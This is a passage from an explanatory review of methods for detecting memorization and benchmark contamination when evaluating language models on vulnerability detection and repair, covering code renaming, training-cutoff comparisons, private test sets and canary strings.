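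Renaming also made models worse at predicting a program's output, even though it didn't change what the program did. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, first-attempt accuracy fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that names help models retrieve memorized patterns. That may be part of the explanation, but the renamed code could also be harder to follow, as it would be for a person if `total` and `count` became `var1` and `var2`.

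In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced names in code with similar names, neutral placeholders and names borrowed from unrelated code. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative, and misleading names often pulled the models' answers toward the wrong meaning. Renaming mattered less when a model could work out the answer from nearby code. Shen and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on names, but they don't treat the drops in performance as proof of memorization.

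Renaming can improve one part of a score while lowering another. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) reports that random names lowered recall by 4–5 percentage points in a test of recognizing algorithms, but raised precision. Precision may have risen because misleading names, such as `sort` for a method that does something else, no longer caused false alarms. In a vulnerability test, the name `unsafe_copy` could similarly cause a false alarm on a safe function. F1 might therefore stay nearly unchanged after renaming because a loss in recall and a gain in precision cancel out.

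### Comparing the loss on old and new code

A better design applies the same changes to some vulnerabilities whose fixes came out before the model's training cutoff and some whose fixes came out after it. The model can't have memorized the new fixes in pretraining, so the loss on those items shows how much the changes hurt without such memory. The tester then subtracts it from the loss on the old items:

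extra loss = (old items, original − old items, changed) − (new items, original − new items, changed)

Suppose changing the code lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 58% on old items and from 60% to 52% on new ones. The loss is 4 points larger on the old items (12 points versus 8). A tester who looked only at the old items might attribute all 12 points to memorization.

This design needs many items. If the changes alter the correctness of 20% of the model's answers in each group, an extra loss of 4 points measured on 100 old and 100 new items would have a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 16 points. The tester would need about 900 items in each group to distinguish that loss from zero.

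No published study appears to have done this for vulnerability detection. The closest is a study of program repair by De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They used nine kinds of change on Java bugs from Defects4J and the newer GitBug-Java, and asked for repairs ten times for each version of each bug. On Defects4J, all seven models did worse on the changed code, by 4 to 16 points. They also ran three of the models on GitBug-Java:

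| Model | Change on Defects4J | Change on GitBug-Java | Extra loss on Defects4J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 points (409 bugs) | +0.3 (37 bugs) | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 (349 bugs) | +1.8 (17 bugs) | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.8 (279 bugs) | −8.7 (15 bugs) | −2.9 |

The results for Claude and GPT-4o are what one would expect if memorization had raised their scores on the older bugs. GPT-4o-mini shows the opposite pattern, but with so few new bugs, none of the changes on GitBug-Java was statistically significant. The new bugs also date from January to October 2023, and De Koning and colleagues give the models' cutoffs as October or about November 2023, so many of the fixes could have been in the training data.

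The selection of bugs probably exaggerated the losses. The comparison included only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in their original form. Some of those repairs would have been lucky, so the model would tend to do worse on a second try even if the code had not changed. StarCoder2's success rate fell from 13.9% to 6.1% on 36 such bugs, but a rate of 13.9% means that many of them had been repaired only once in ten attempts. Testing the model again on the original code would show how much of the fall was due to luck.

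De Koning and colleagues also checked whether the losses were larger on familiar code. For the four open models, they sorted the Defects4J bugs by NLL, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. The loss was largest for the most predictable fifth of the bugs, which is consistent with memorization. But for three of the models it rose again for the least predictable code, perhaps because they already performed poorly on it. The same effect could increase the loss on new items, which would make the extra loss on old items look too small.

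Renaming alone rarely made repair worse in this study, except with Gemma 2. Rewriting an `else if` as an `if` inside an `else` had the most consistent effect on Claude and GPT-4o. A test that only renames variables, like the one on CVEfixes, could therefore miss a model's dependence on familiar code structure.

For a vulnerability test, the old and new items should have similar kinds of flaws and, where possible, come from the same projects, since some projects use more informative identifiers than others. The tester should change both versions in each vulnerable–patched pair in the same way and report pair accuracy. Trying synonyms before meaningless placeholders also makes sense. Changing `reply` to `response` alters the exact text but keeps most of the meaning, so an extra loss of accuracy with synonyms is better evidence of memorization than one that appears only with placeholders such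 as `var1`.

An extra loss of zero would not rule out contamination. The fine-tuned Qwen models kept nearly all of their memorized verdicts when the code changed, so this comparison would have shown no sign of memorization.

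## Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

A tester can also leave the code unchanged and check whether a model does better on vulnerabilities fixed before its training cutoff than on later ones, which it can't have memorized in pretraining. This is easier than rewriting code and works with any model whose developer publishes a cutoff. However, older and newer vulnerabilities can differ in other ways, so a difference in scores may not be due to memorization.

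### Choosing the dates

For each item, the tester needs the date when the answer first became public, which is usually the date of the fix. Finding that date can take careful checking. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research, dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, online or in print, and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

Many security studies date each item by its CVE record, although the fix can be public weeks earlier, as happened with the missing asterisk. Fixes the model may have memorized can then end up in the post-cutoff group, which makes any advantage on older items look smaller. A repository's creation date is even less useful because the repository can be years older than the bug used in a test, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

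The tester should also leave out items from around the cutoff. Developers often give only a month, and they may have had private access to material before it became public. These are some recent cutoffs that *BioStudyBench* lists, with the first fixes that would count as new if the tester leaves a margin of one month:

| Model | Stated cutoff | First new fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
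| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | November 2025 |

In early December 2026, a tester would have about four months of new fixes for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13 months for Qwen3.8. Test items also stop being new as developers release models with later cutoffs. Lu and Lagaisse built VentiVul from CVEs newer than the models they tested, but all of them predate Claude Opus 5.5's cutoff. Telling a model to ignore information from after a certain date doesn't solve the problem, because models still use it.

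### Matching the two groups

The older and newer groups should have similar projects, flaw types, function lengths and shares of vulnerable functions. The last of these can change F1 a lot on its own. Suppose a model flags 60% of vulnerable functions and 20% of non-vulnerable ones, whatever their age:

| | Half vulnerable | One-fifth vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions | 100 | 100 |
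| Non-vulnerable functions | 100 | 400 |
| Correct alarms | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms | 20 | 80 |
| Precision | 75% | 43% |
| **F1** | **0.67** | **0.50** |

If half the code samples from before the cutoff were vulnerable but only one-fifth of those from after it were, F1 could fall from 0.67 to 0.50 even if the model had memorized nothing. Pairing each vulnerable sample with its patched version avoids this, because half of each group is then vulnerable.

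A difference in flaw types before and after the cutoff can also distort the comparison. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) describes an agent that receives a fix for a Linux kernel bug and writes a program that triggers the bug. In its stronger setting, the agent succeeded in 64.5% of ordinary cases but only 29.2% of race conditions, which are bugs that depend on the timing of events. Race conditions made up about 24% of the cases both before and after the cutoff, so they don't distort this comparison. If they had made up half of the newer group, its expected success rate would have been about 9 percentage points lower for that reason alone.

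When exact matching would leave too few items, the tester can compare older and newer items within each flaw type and average the differences, using the same weights for both groups.

### How many items are enough

For a score that is a simple percentage, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. If a model gets 60% of 100 older items right and 50% of 100 newer ones, the difference is 10 points, plus or minus about 14. This result is consistent with either a large benefit from memorization or none.

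The formula assumes that the items are independent, but security fixes often aren't. *Revelio* (2026) tested an agent on ten CVEs from after the cutoff and found results consistent with those on older bugs. However, four of the ten were in two source files, and three more were in Wireshark. A tester can allow for this by resampling whole projects instead of individual functions when calculating the interval.

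Testing more models on the same CVEs doesn't increase the number of distinct vulnerabilities. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) compared the dates of 40 CVEs with the training cutoffs of several models and found 16 post-cutoff results in each test setting, but these came from only three distinct CVEs. The paper sensibly doesn't report a pooled before-and-after comparison.

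### The date audit in JavaVulBench

*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) includes a date check in its benchmark of about 30,600 Java methods from 1,740 CVEs. One of its test sets contains 12,139 methods from CVEs dated July 2023 or later. For each model, the date check labels a method "risky" if its CVE came out by the model's training cutoff and "clean" if it came out later.

| Model | Cutoff | Risky share of test set | F1, all methods | F1, clean methods |
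|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

If memorization had raised the scores on risky methods, leaving those methods out should lower F1. Szolnoki and Antal's figures show that F1 rose for three of the four strongest commercial-interface models and fell for DeepSeek-v3, although they report that all four gained. They suggest that scores rose because the older vulnerabilities were harder.

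The F1 scores also come from a sample of only 200 methods, and the score for all methods includes the clean ones. If the sample had the same mix as the full test set, about 25 of its methods would be risky for GPT-4o. F1 on those 25 would have to be around 0.2 to lower the overall score from 0.528 to 0.488. At the whole dataset's vulnerability rate of about 17%, only about four of the 25 would be vulnerable. Catching one more of those four could nearly double the F1 score on the risky methods.

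Szolnoki and Antal tested four other models on the same sample, and three did better on the clean methods while one scored the same. These results add less evidence than they seem to, because a few unusually hard older methods could have lowered several models' scores at once. Separate scores for the risky and clean methods, with the number of vulnerable methods in each, would be easier to interpret.

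### A retest on vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025

Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2023 in seven programming languages. For a retest, they used the same method to collect vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, after the model's cutoff. They call the retested model GPT-4 in their discussion but list GPT-4o in their results table.

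Shu and colleagues asked the model to say whether a function was vulnerable and, in a separate task, to find the vulnerable lines in a function that was. They tried each task with and without three worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Examples in prompt | F1, 2016–2023 | F1, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the function vulnerable? | None | 0.530 | 0.440 |
| Is the function vulnerable? | Three | 0.707 | 0.780 |
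| Which lines are vulnerable? | None | 0.455 | 0.342 |
| Which lines are vulnerable? | Three | 0.664 | 0.345 |

Shu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't merely memorize. One score rose from 0.707 to 0.780, which supports this, but the other three fell, one of them by nearly half. They attribute the low scores for finding lines to the difficulty of the task, but the original test used the same task. Memorizing a fix would help a model find the exact lines, so the drop is consistent with memorization.

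The drop could also have come from the fine-tuning or the worked examples. Shu and colleagues split the original functions at random and chose examples from the training set by their similarity to the test function. Unless they kept each vulnerable function in the same split as its patched version, the most similar example to a vulnerable function could have been that patched version, with the opposite label. A model that copied labels from such examples would do worse than chance, which might explain why adding examples lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning from 48% to 36%.

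The newer vulnerabilities therefore differ from the older ones in their relation to both the fine-tuning data and the pretraining data, and the four scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

### Results from security agents

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *CyberGym*, dividing 1,507 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects by disclosure date. An agent receives a description of the flaw and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if it writes an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one. The intervals below are calculated from their counts with Newcombe's method, which handles low success rates better than the simple formula.

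| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | 95% interval for before minus after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 | −9 to 5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 | −1 to 7 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 | −7 to 4 points |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 | −5 to 2 points |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had limited impact. They are probably right about three of the models. For GPT-4.1, the interval includes a gain of 7 points, which would account for most of its success rate on older vulnerabilities. Up to 139 of the 142 newer items came from a separate round of data collection, so the two groups may differ in ways other than age.

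CyberGym is less sensitive to some kinds of memorization than a yes-or-no test, because the description already gives the agent much of what an advisory would contain. In a harder version without descriptions, GPT-4.1 succeeded on 3.5% of the vulnerabilities and on the same share of the newer ones (5 of 142). This is mildly reassuring, although five successes are very few.

The kernel agent in *Patch-to-PoC* succeeded slightly more often on bugs patched before its model's cutoff of 30 September 2024. In the stronger setting, it succeeded on 58.6% of the 58 older bugs and 52.4% of the 42 newer ones. In the weaker setting, the rates were 48.3% and 45.2%. Neither difference was significant, and the interval for the first difference was roughly −13 to 26 percentage points. Outcomes also varied by chance, with 18 of the 100 changing when the researchers repeated the stronger run. The agent received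 the fix in every case, so memorizing it would have added little, though the model might still have memorized published code that triggered the bug.

In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found clearer signs of an advantage on older bugs. They asked agents to repair 534 Linux kernel crashes that an automated testing tool had reported between April 2024 and December 2025. A language-model judge checked whether each repair had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. The agents' repairs matched up to 25% more often for bugs fixed before the cutoff.

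One would expect an advantage in matching repairs if the models remembered some of the developers' fixes. The advantage doesn't prove that they did, since some older bugs may have had more obvious fixes. For example, almost any correct repair of a bug like the missing asterisk would match the developers' fix.

*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) describes research on deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first, in which models sometimes scored higher on items from after the cutoff than on earlier ones. None of these before-and-after comparisons covers a model as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

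### Why a gap alone isn't enough

Evertz and colleagues recommend comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, but they write that a significant drop afterward "may indicate the absence of leakage". Such a drop usually suggests leakage, because a model that scored higher on older items through memorization should do worse on newer ones. They may have meant the absence of a significant drop.

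Neither a drop nor a stable score is conclusive, however. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed this with forecasting questions, which ask whether an event will happen by a certain date. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorized the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones.

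Zhang and Stadie attribute this to the models knowing more about the world as it was close to their cutoffs. Something similar could happen with code. A model with a cutoff in April 2026 may know the Linux kernel's functions and conventions as they stood that month. A bug fixed in June would probably be in familiar code, while one fixed a year later might involve functions the model had never seen. The model could do worse on the later bug without having memorized either fix.

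The underlying problem is that a tester sees only the total on the left:

score on older items = score without memorization + gain from memorization

Suppose a model gets 70% of the items from before its training cutoff right and 58% of the newer ones. Memorization might have added 12 points to its score on the older items. Or the older items might have been easier, and the model would have scored 70% on them without memorization. Testing more items would give a more precise estimate of the 70%, but wouldn't show how much of it came from memorization.

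Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone can't show how much memorization helped. Without further assumptions, the gain from memorization in this example could be anything from zero to 70 points. Equal scores don't rule out memorization either. If the older items were 10 points harder and memorization added 10 points, the model would score the same on both groups. The higher scores on clean methods in JavaVulBench could hide some memorization in this way.

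### Adding a second model

One remedy is to run the same items on a second model with a much later cutoff. Suppose a tester wants to audit model A and collects fixes from three months on each side of its cutoff, leaving a short gap in the middle. Model B has a cutoff a year later, so both groups could have been in its training data. These are invented scores:

| | Fixes before A's cutoff | Fixes after A's cutoff | Drop |
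|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Model B | 76% | 69% | 7 points |

B's drop can't be due to its own cutoff, because both groups are older than that. If the newer fixes are harder by the same amount for both models, they should cost A about 7 points too. The other 5 points are then an estimate of how much A gained from memorization:

extra drop = (70 − 58) − (76 − 69) = 5 points

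This comparison only works under several assumptions. One is that the newer items are harder by the same amount for both models, which is unlikely if B is very weak. In a test made of vulnerable–patched pairs, a model that always answers "vulnerable" gets 50% of functions right in both groups. If B did this, its score would not drop, and all 12 points of A's drop would look like memorization. This could happen in practice, because many models do little better than chance at vulnerability detection.

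Zhang and Stadie saw the same effect in their forecasting tests. With a well-matched comparison model, they found no significant gain from memorization for their main target, an open Qwen model. The estimated gain was larger when they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. They recommend choosing the comparison model in advance by checking that its scores and the target's change similarly over time on questions that neither could have memorized.

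Memorization must also raise B's scores by about the same amount on both groups. If B has memorized the older fixes better because they have had longer to spread, its drop will be too large and the estimate for A will be too small.

Last, the comparison assumes that only memorization changes suddenly for A at its cutoff. A's general familiarity with the code should fade gradually, so the tester should use fixes from close to the cutoff. A wide gap around the cutoff makes it more certain that only the older group could be in A's training data, but gives A's knowledge more time to become outdated. Comparing A with B doesn't correct for this, because B's knowledge extends past both groups.

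A comparison model with a cutoff before both groups can't have memorized any of the fixes, so it avoids the problem of B's memory. Zhang and Stadie use such a model to estimate the average gain across all older items. The comparison model still has to lose familiarity with newer code at the same rate as A, and an older model may be too weak for that.

A tester can check the method by repeating the calculation with false cutoff dates. A large extra drop at a false date would suggest a cause other than memorization. Zhang and Stadie did this check with LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, using models with 2025 cutoffs for comparison. GPT-4o had an extra drop of 9.0 points at its cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an extra drop of 9.5 points at its cutoff. Neither had a significant extra drop at the other five dates. This is good evidence that the method can detect memorization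 in coding tests, though both models are old and the problems weren't security fixes.

The size of the estimate is less reliable. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model on the same news-style documents about forecasting questions, but left the outcomes out of one copy's documents. On their scoring scale, the drop at the cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 for the other. The true average gain from seeing the outcomes was 0.024. Part of the excess arose because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which biased the model toward "no" and hurt its answers to later questions. A model trained on many functions labeled vulnerable could develop a similar bias.

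Like the comparison of rewritten old and new code, this method needs a lot of data. If exactly one of A and B is correct on 30% of items, a margin of error of ±5 points would require about 900 items in each group, all from within a few months of A's cutoff.

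## Using private code and regularly renewed test sets

Using private code avoids most problems with training cutoff dates. If a company has never published its source code, bug reports or fixes, a language model can't have learned them from the web. But the tester then has to find public vulnerabilities similar enough to the private ones for a fair comparison.

### The Teamscale study

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser et al., 2025) compared five models on public and private vulnerabilities. The public set had 100 CVEs from CWE-Bench-Java, a benchmark of open-source Java projects. The private set had 35 security bugs from Teamscale, a commercial tool that monitors software quality. Security experts had confirmed each bug, and engineers at CQSE, the company that makes Teamscale, had fixed it. Two of the five researchers work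 at CQSE.

For each bug, the model received the full pre-fix text of every file that the developers changed to fix it. The model had to name the methods (Java's functions) that needed repair, and it could report any number of vulnerabilities. The researchers counted a bug as found if any report named at least one method that the developers had changed. They counted every report that named none of these methods as a false alarm, even if it described another real flaw.

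| Model | F1, public | F1, Teamscale | Statistically significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.51 | Precision, recall |
| o3-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | Precision, recall, F1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.35 | Precision, F1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 | None |

F1 fell by about 20 points on average (22 by the figures in the table). Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and average recall from 67% to 45%.

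Dozono and colleagues call this strong evidence that contamination inflates scores, but warn that one private system can't represent all private code. The results are good evidence that these models did worse on the Teamscale bugs, but the reason is much less clear because the two sets differ in more than whether the models may have seen them in training.

### Other explanations for the gap

One difference is the mix of flaws. Dozono and colleagues sorted the bugs into two classes: access control, and injection, where a program treats an attacker's input as code or commands. Access control made up 46 of the 100 public bugs but 25 of the 35 private ones. On the public set, the models' average recall was 72% for access control and 63% for injection. With Teamscale's mix, their recall on public bugs would have been:

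(25 × 72% + 10 × 63%) / 35 ≈ 69%

This is slightly higher than the actual 67%, so class balance doesn't explain the gap. Correcting for it would widen the difference in recall from 22 points to 24.

But the classes are broad. All 46 public access-control bugs are path traversals, in which an attacker uses a file name containing `..` to reach files outside the permitted folder. Teamscale's bugs had no labels this specific, so its access-control class could also include other flaws, such as missing permission checks. Path traversals look alike from one project to the next, whereas spotting a missing permission check requires knowing who should have access. F1 fell by an average of 27 points for access control and 16 for injection, as expected if the private access-control bugs were of harder kinds. GPT-4o did slightly better on Teamscale's injection bugs than on the public ones, although Teamscale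 had only ten.

The private code may also be harder in other ways. Teamscale has 1.7 million lines of code, about six times the average for the benchmark's projects, so the information needed to recognize a flaw may more often be in a file the model didn't receive. CQSE also reviews its code and runs security scanners, which may catch the easy flaws early.

The scoring could add to the difference. If a file has 20 methods and the fix changed four, a model that picks one at random has a 20% chance of finding the bug. If the fix changed only one, the chance is 5%. A fair comparison would need similar numbers of methods and changed methods per file in both sets.

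Even with well-matched bugs, a lower score on private code wouldn't show that models had memorized the public fixes. Models may handle open-source libraries and conventions better than a company's internal ones. Private code also doesn't always lower scores. Dozono and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of code completion and summarization in which models did worse on closed-source C++ but not on closed-source C#.

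The cause of the lower Teamscale scores may not matter much to a company that wants to scan its own code. That code will also be unfamiliar to the model, so the scores are a useful warning. For measuring contamination, a good control would be to give both sets to experienced reviewers, or to a conventional program-analysis tool that has no training data. If they also do worse on Teamscale, its bugs are probably harder. Adding path traversal bugs from several other private systems would help too.

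### The study's date split

Dozono and colleagues also split the public set by the year of each CVE record, into 81 bugs from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onward.

| Model | Training cutoff | F1, before 2023 | F1, 2023 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
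| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Only three of the 15 drops they tested were significant: GPT-4o's recall and o3-mini's recall and F1. They call the results inconclusive and suggest that a training cutoff may not fully remove contamination. One reason they give is that the vulnerable code could have been public before the cutoff. Another is that newer code may resemble the training data because AI tools helped write it.

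A simpler explanation is that most of the CVEs in the later group also came out before the models' cutoffs, so the models could have seen them too. Only one of the group's 19 CVEs dates from 2024, and no model has a cutoff before October 2023. If the other 18 were spread evenly over 2023, about 14 came out before October, and some of their fixes would have been public even earlier. For the two Claude models, at least 18 of the 19 came out before the cutoff.

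The comparison still shows how much scores can vary between groups of public bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 fell by 11 points between the two groups, and the average for all five models fell by 13. Some of this may be chance, since 19 bugs is a small sample, and some may be contamination, since the older fixes had longer to spread online. But if differences this large can arise within one public benchmark, something other than contamination could easily account for a good part of the 22-point gap with Teamscale.

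### Collecting new vulnerabilities automatically

Few testers have access to private code with confirmed vulnerabilities, so many collect new public CVEs instead. *SecureMind* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that automates most of this work. The tester enters a model's training cutoff in a short script. The tool searches six public sources, including the NVD and GitHub's security advisories, and discards records that lack a description, a flaw type or a link to the code. It then extracts vulnerable–patched pairs from the fix commits.

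The SecureMind team collected 1,078 functions this way, half vulnerable and half patched. They report that all the vulnerabilities became known after September 2024, the latest cutoff among the ten models they tested. Downloading and preparing the data took less than five hours. They then used 14 kinds of code change to expand the set to about 16,000 samples, but these still represent at most 539 vulnerabilities, so the expansion adds much less statistical evidence than the sample count suggests.

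Automated tests can still use the wrong dates. SecureMind selects vulnerabilities by report date, which can be later than the fix, and relies on the tester to enter the right training cutoff. It lists April 2023 for GPT-4o, while Dozono and colleagues list October 2023. The discrepancy did no harm here because SecureMind used the September 2024 date for every model, but a tester who relied on the earlier date could have included six months of exposed fixes. SecureMind's separate test on compiled code also includes a CVE from 2021, so the date filter evidently didn't cover everything.

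Sometimes the tester can't establish a model's training cutoff. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) used plugin vulnerabilities disclosed in September and October 2025 and assumed the models' cutoffs were in the first half of that year. It argues that there was no sign of leakage because every model missed one of the earliest vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence, since a model can recall some fixes and not others.

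Careful selection can also leave very few items. AI Beat (2026) describes N-Day-Bench, a test that uses only vulnerabilities disclosed after a model's cutoff. Each run scans 1,000 GitHub advisories, and in April 2026 only 47 met its quality standards. If a model solved half of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Each new batch may be easier or harder than the last, so the tester should run every model on the same batch before ranking them.

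Changes in the kinds of vulnerability that appear make scores hard to compare over time. *CVE-Factory* (2026) introduces LiveCVEBench, which had 190 tasks in 14 programming languages and keeps adding new CVEs. Nearly all the models did worse on CVEs from after the models' own release dates. The paper gives two explanations that the comparison can't separate: contamination of the older items, and a shift in vulnerability types, such as toward flaws in AI tools like LangChain. The comparison also divides CVEs by a model's release date instead of its training cutoff, so the older group includes some CVEs that the model couldn't have seen.

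A benchmark that can add new CVEs doesn't necessarily use them. In *TOSSS*, Damie, Ertan and colleagues (2026) give a model the vulnerable and patched versions of a function in random order and ask it to choose one. The score is the share of pairs for which the model chooses the patched version, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The 14 models tested scored from 0.48 to 0.89 on 500 C and C++ functions and 500 Java functions.

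TOSSS builds on MegaVul, a program that can extract new fixes from CVE records as they appear. But for the published test, Damie and colleagues used a dataset that MegaVul's developers had already released, and they don't describe filtering it by date. One of their examples is a CVE from 2019. On C and C++ code, the score rose from 0.752 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.808 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.864 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer models may well be better at recognizing secure code, but the fixes had also been public for longer when those models were trained, so there was more opportunity for them to enter the training data. Running the same test on new CVEs would help separate these two explanations.

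### Checking new items for overlap

A new CVE may concern old code. Several projects can contain copies of the same function, and advisories often reuse standard wording. A tester should therefore compare each new batch with older data before describing it as uncontaminated.

In *BenchGuard*, Mahmud, Rawajfih and colleagues (2026) propose a two-layer method for dealing with overlap. The first layer looks for near-duplicates in the training data, filters out boilerplate and scores how similar the records are, then weights the training records by their risk of contamination.

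The second layer applies statistical tests to the model's answers to find results that genuine reasoning would be unlikely to produce at the observed accuracy. For example, a model might be right 60% of the time overall but get all 20 overlapping records right. If overlap made no difference and the records were independent, the probability of this would be 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000.

Mahmud and colleagues ran five experiments and found that overlap between training and test data raised scores. The gain disappeared on records that didn't overlap, which is good evidence that leakage caused it. They also separated two mechanisms behind the gain by deliberately adding leaked records. The first layer suits detectors that the tester trains, but it can't change a commercial model's pretraining data.

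They also report that a classical machine-learning system trained with proper data controls beat a combination of five neural encoders by more than 13 percentage points. They argue that this challenges the idea that more complex models do better. But if the neural system didn't have the same controls, the two systems differed in both model type and data treatment.

### How a clean test set ages

Like VentiVul, some other test sets now predate the training cutoffs of newer models. The 47 vulnerabilities in N-Day-Bench's April 2026 run were new to the models tested then, but all of them could be in Claude Opus 5.5's training data. Every vulnerability collected for the 2025 SecureMind paper could be in that data too.

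A test set can even be out of date when it is published. In the October 2026 benchmark by He and colleagues, only three of the 300 CVEs were published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, one after the release of GLM-5.2, and none after the release of any other model they tested. Large benchmarks take time to build, and their developers usually want to test the latest models.

Wu and colleagues measured how many fixes for ordinary bugs end up in a training corpus. They searched The Stack v2 for the fixes in six bug-fixing benchmarks and found between 62% and 79% of each benchmark's fixes, including 79% for SWE-bench Verified. Security fixes may differ, but these results show that a corpus can contain most of a public benchmark's answers even if the corpus's makers didn't intend to include them.

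Publishing a test set also exposes its labels. A developer may include the set in training data by accident, or train on it deliberately to improve a model's security skills.

Testers can at least track how a test set ages by repeating a date check for each new model. Szolnoki and Antal provide one that takes 30 to 90 seconds to run. When too few usable test cases are left, the tester has to collect more.

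### Protecting a test set

Each way of protecting a test set leaves something exposed, and most make the results harder to reproduce.

| Method | What it can keep out of training data | What remains exposed | Cost in reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | The code, fix and label | Anything the tester sends to a model provider or shares | Outsiders can't check the items or labels |
| Hidden list of public CVEs | The labeled rows | The code, fixes and advisories | Outsiders can't check the selection or labels |
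| Marker string | Marked files, if developers filter them out | Unmarked copies and the original fixes | None |
| Fresh code changes | The exact text of the test | The original code and fixes | Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable |
| Regular renewal | Fixes made after a model's cutoff | Fixes that were public before the recorded date | Every round has different items |

Dozono and colleagues did not publish the Teamscale bugs because the code belongs to CQSE and publication would have made the set useless for measuring contamination. They offer the set to individual research groups on request, which allows some checking, but each copy increases the risk of a leak. Testing a commercial model also means sending the code to its developer. The study used models from companies that had contracts with CQSE, and other testers should check that their contract forbids training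 on what they send.

Hidden tests require readers to trust whoever runs them. *Introducing dfbench v1*, for example, describes a held-out test of defensive security work by depthfirst, a company in the defensive security business. Keeping the items secret keeps them out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong labels, which is a serious drawback in a field where so many labels are wrong.

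A tester can reduce this drawback by publishing the test items' dates, flaw types and programming languages, but not the items themselves. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) provides a template for disclosing contamination and a program that checks completed forms. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the test set before the first run would let others confirm later that nobody had changed it. Once the items are too old to use, the tester can release them along with the models' answers.

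A marker string, often called a canary, is a unique piece of random text that a dataset's makers put in every file. Developers can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has probably seen a marked file. Adding a marker takes almost no effort, but the method depends on developers' cooperation, and a script that extracts the functions or deletes comments may remove the marker. Marking a dataset also doesn't keep its original sources out of training data. For example, a marker in VentiVul wouldn't exclude Ammepalli's e-mail about the missing asterisk.

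Testers can also change the code anew for each test, as *RustMizan* recommends. They can keep the random seed that determines the changes secret until the test is over, then publish it so that others can generate the same code and reproduce the test. Reporting the spread of scores across several seeds would show how much the score depends on one particular set of changes.

Fresh changes may have little effect on the final score. In the study by He and colleagues, each task required an agent to write a program that detects a given vulnerability. The renaming that almost stopped two models from naming CVEs lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on these tasks by only 3 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 2. He and colleagues conclude that recognizing a familiar vulnerability brought only limited gains. That is plausible for this task, although the models could still have remembered something about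 the fixes.

### Finding flaws that nobody has reported

Testers can use flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so the model cannot have seen the fix. OpenZeppelin (2026), reviewing a benchmark for smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), recommended using either undisclosed vulnerabilities or ones newer than the models' training data. *ZeroDayBench* similarly tests whether agents can find and repair 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. The models may still have seen the surrounding code.

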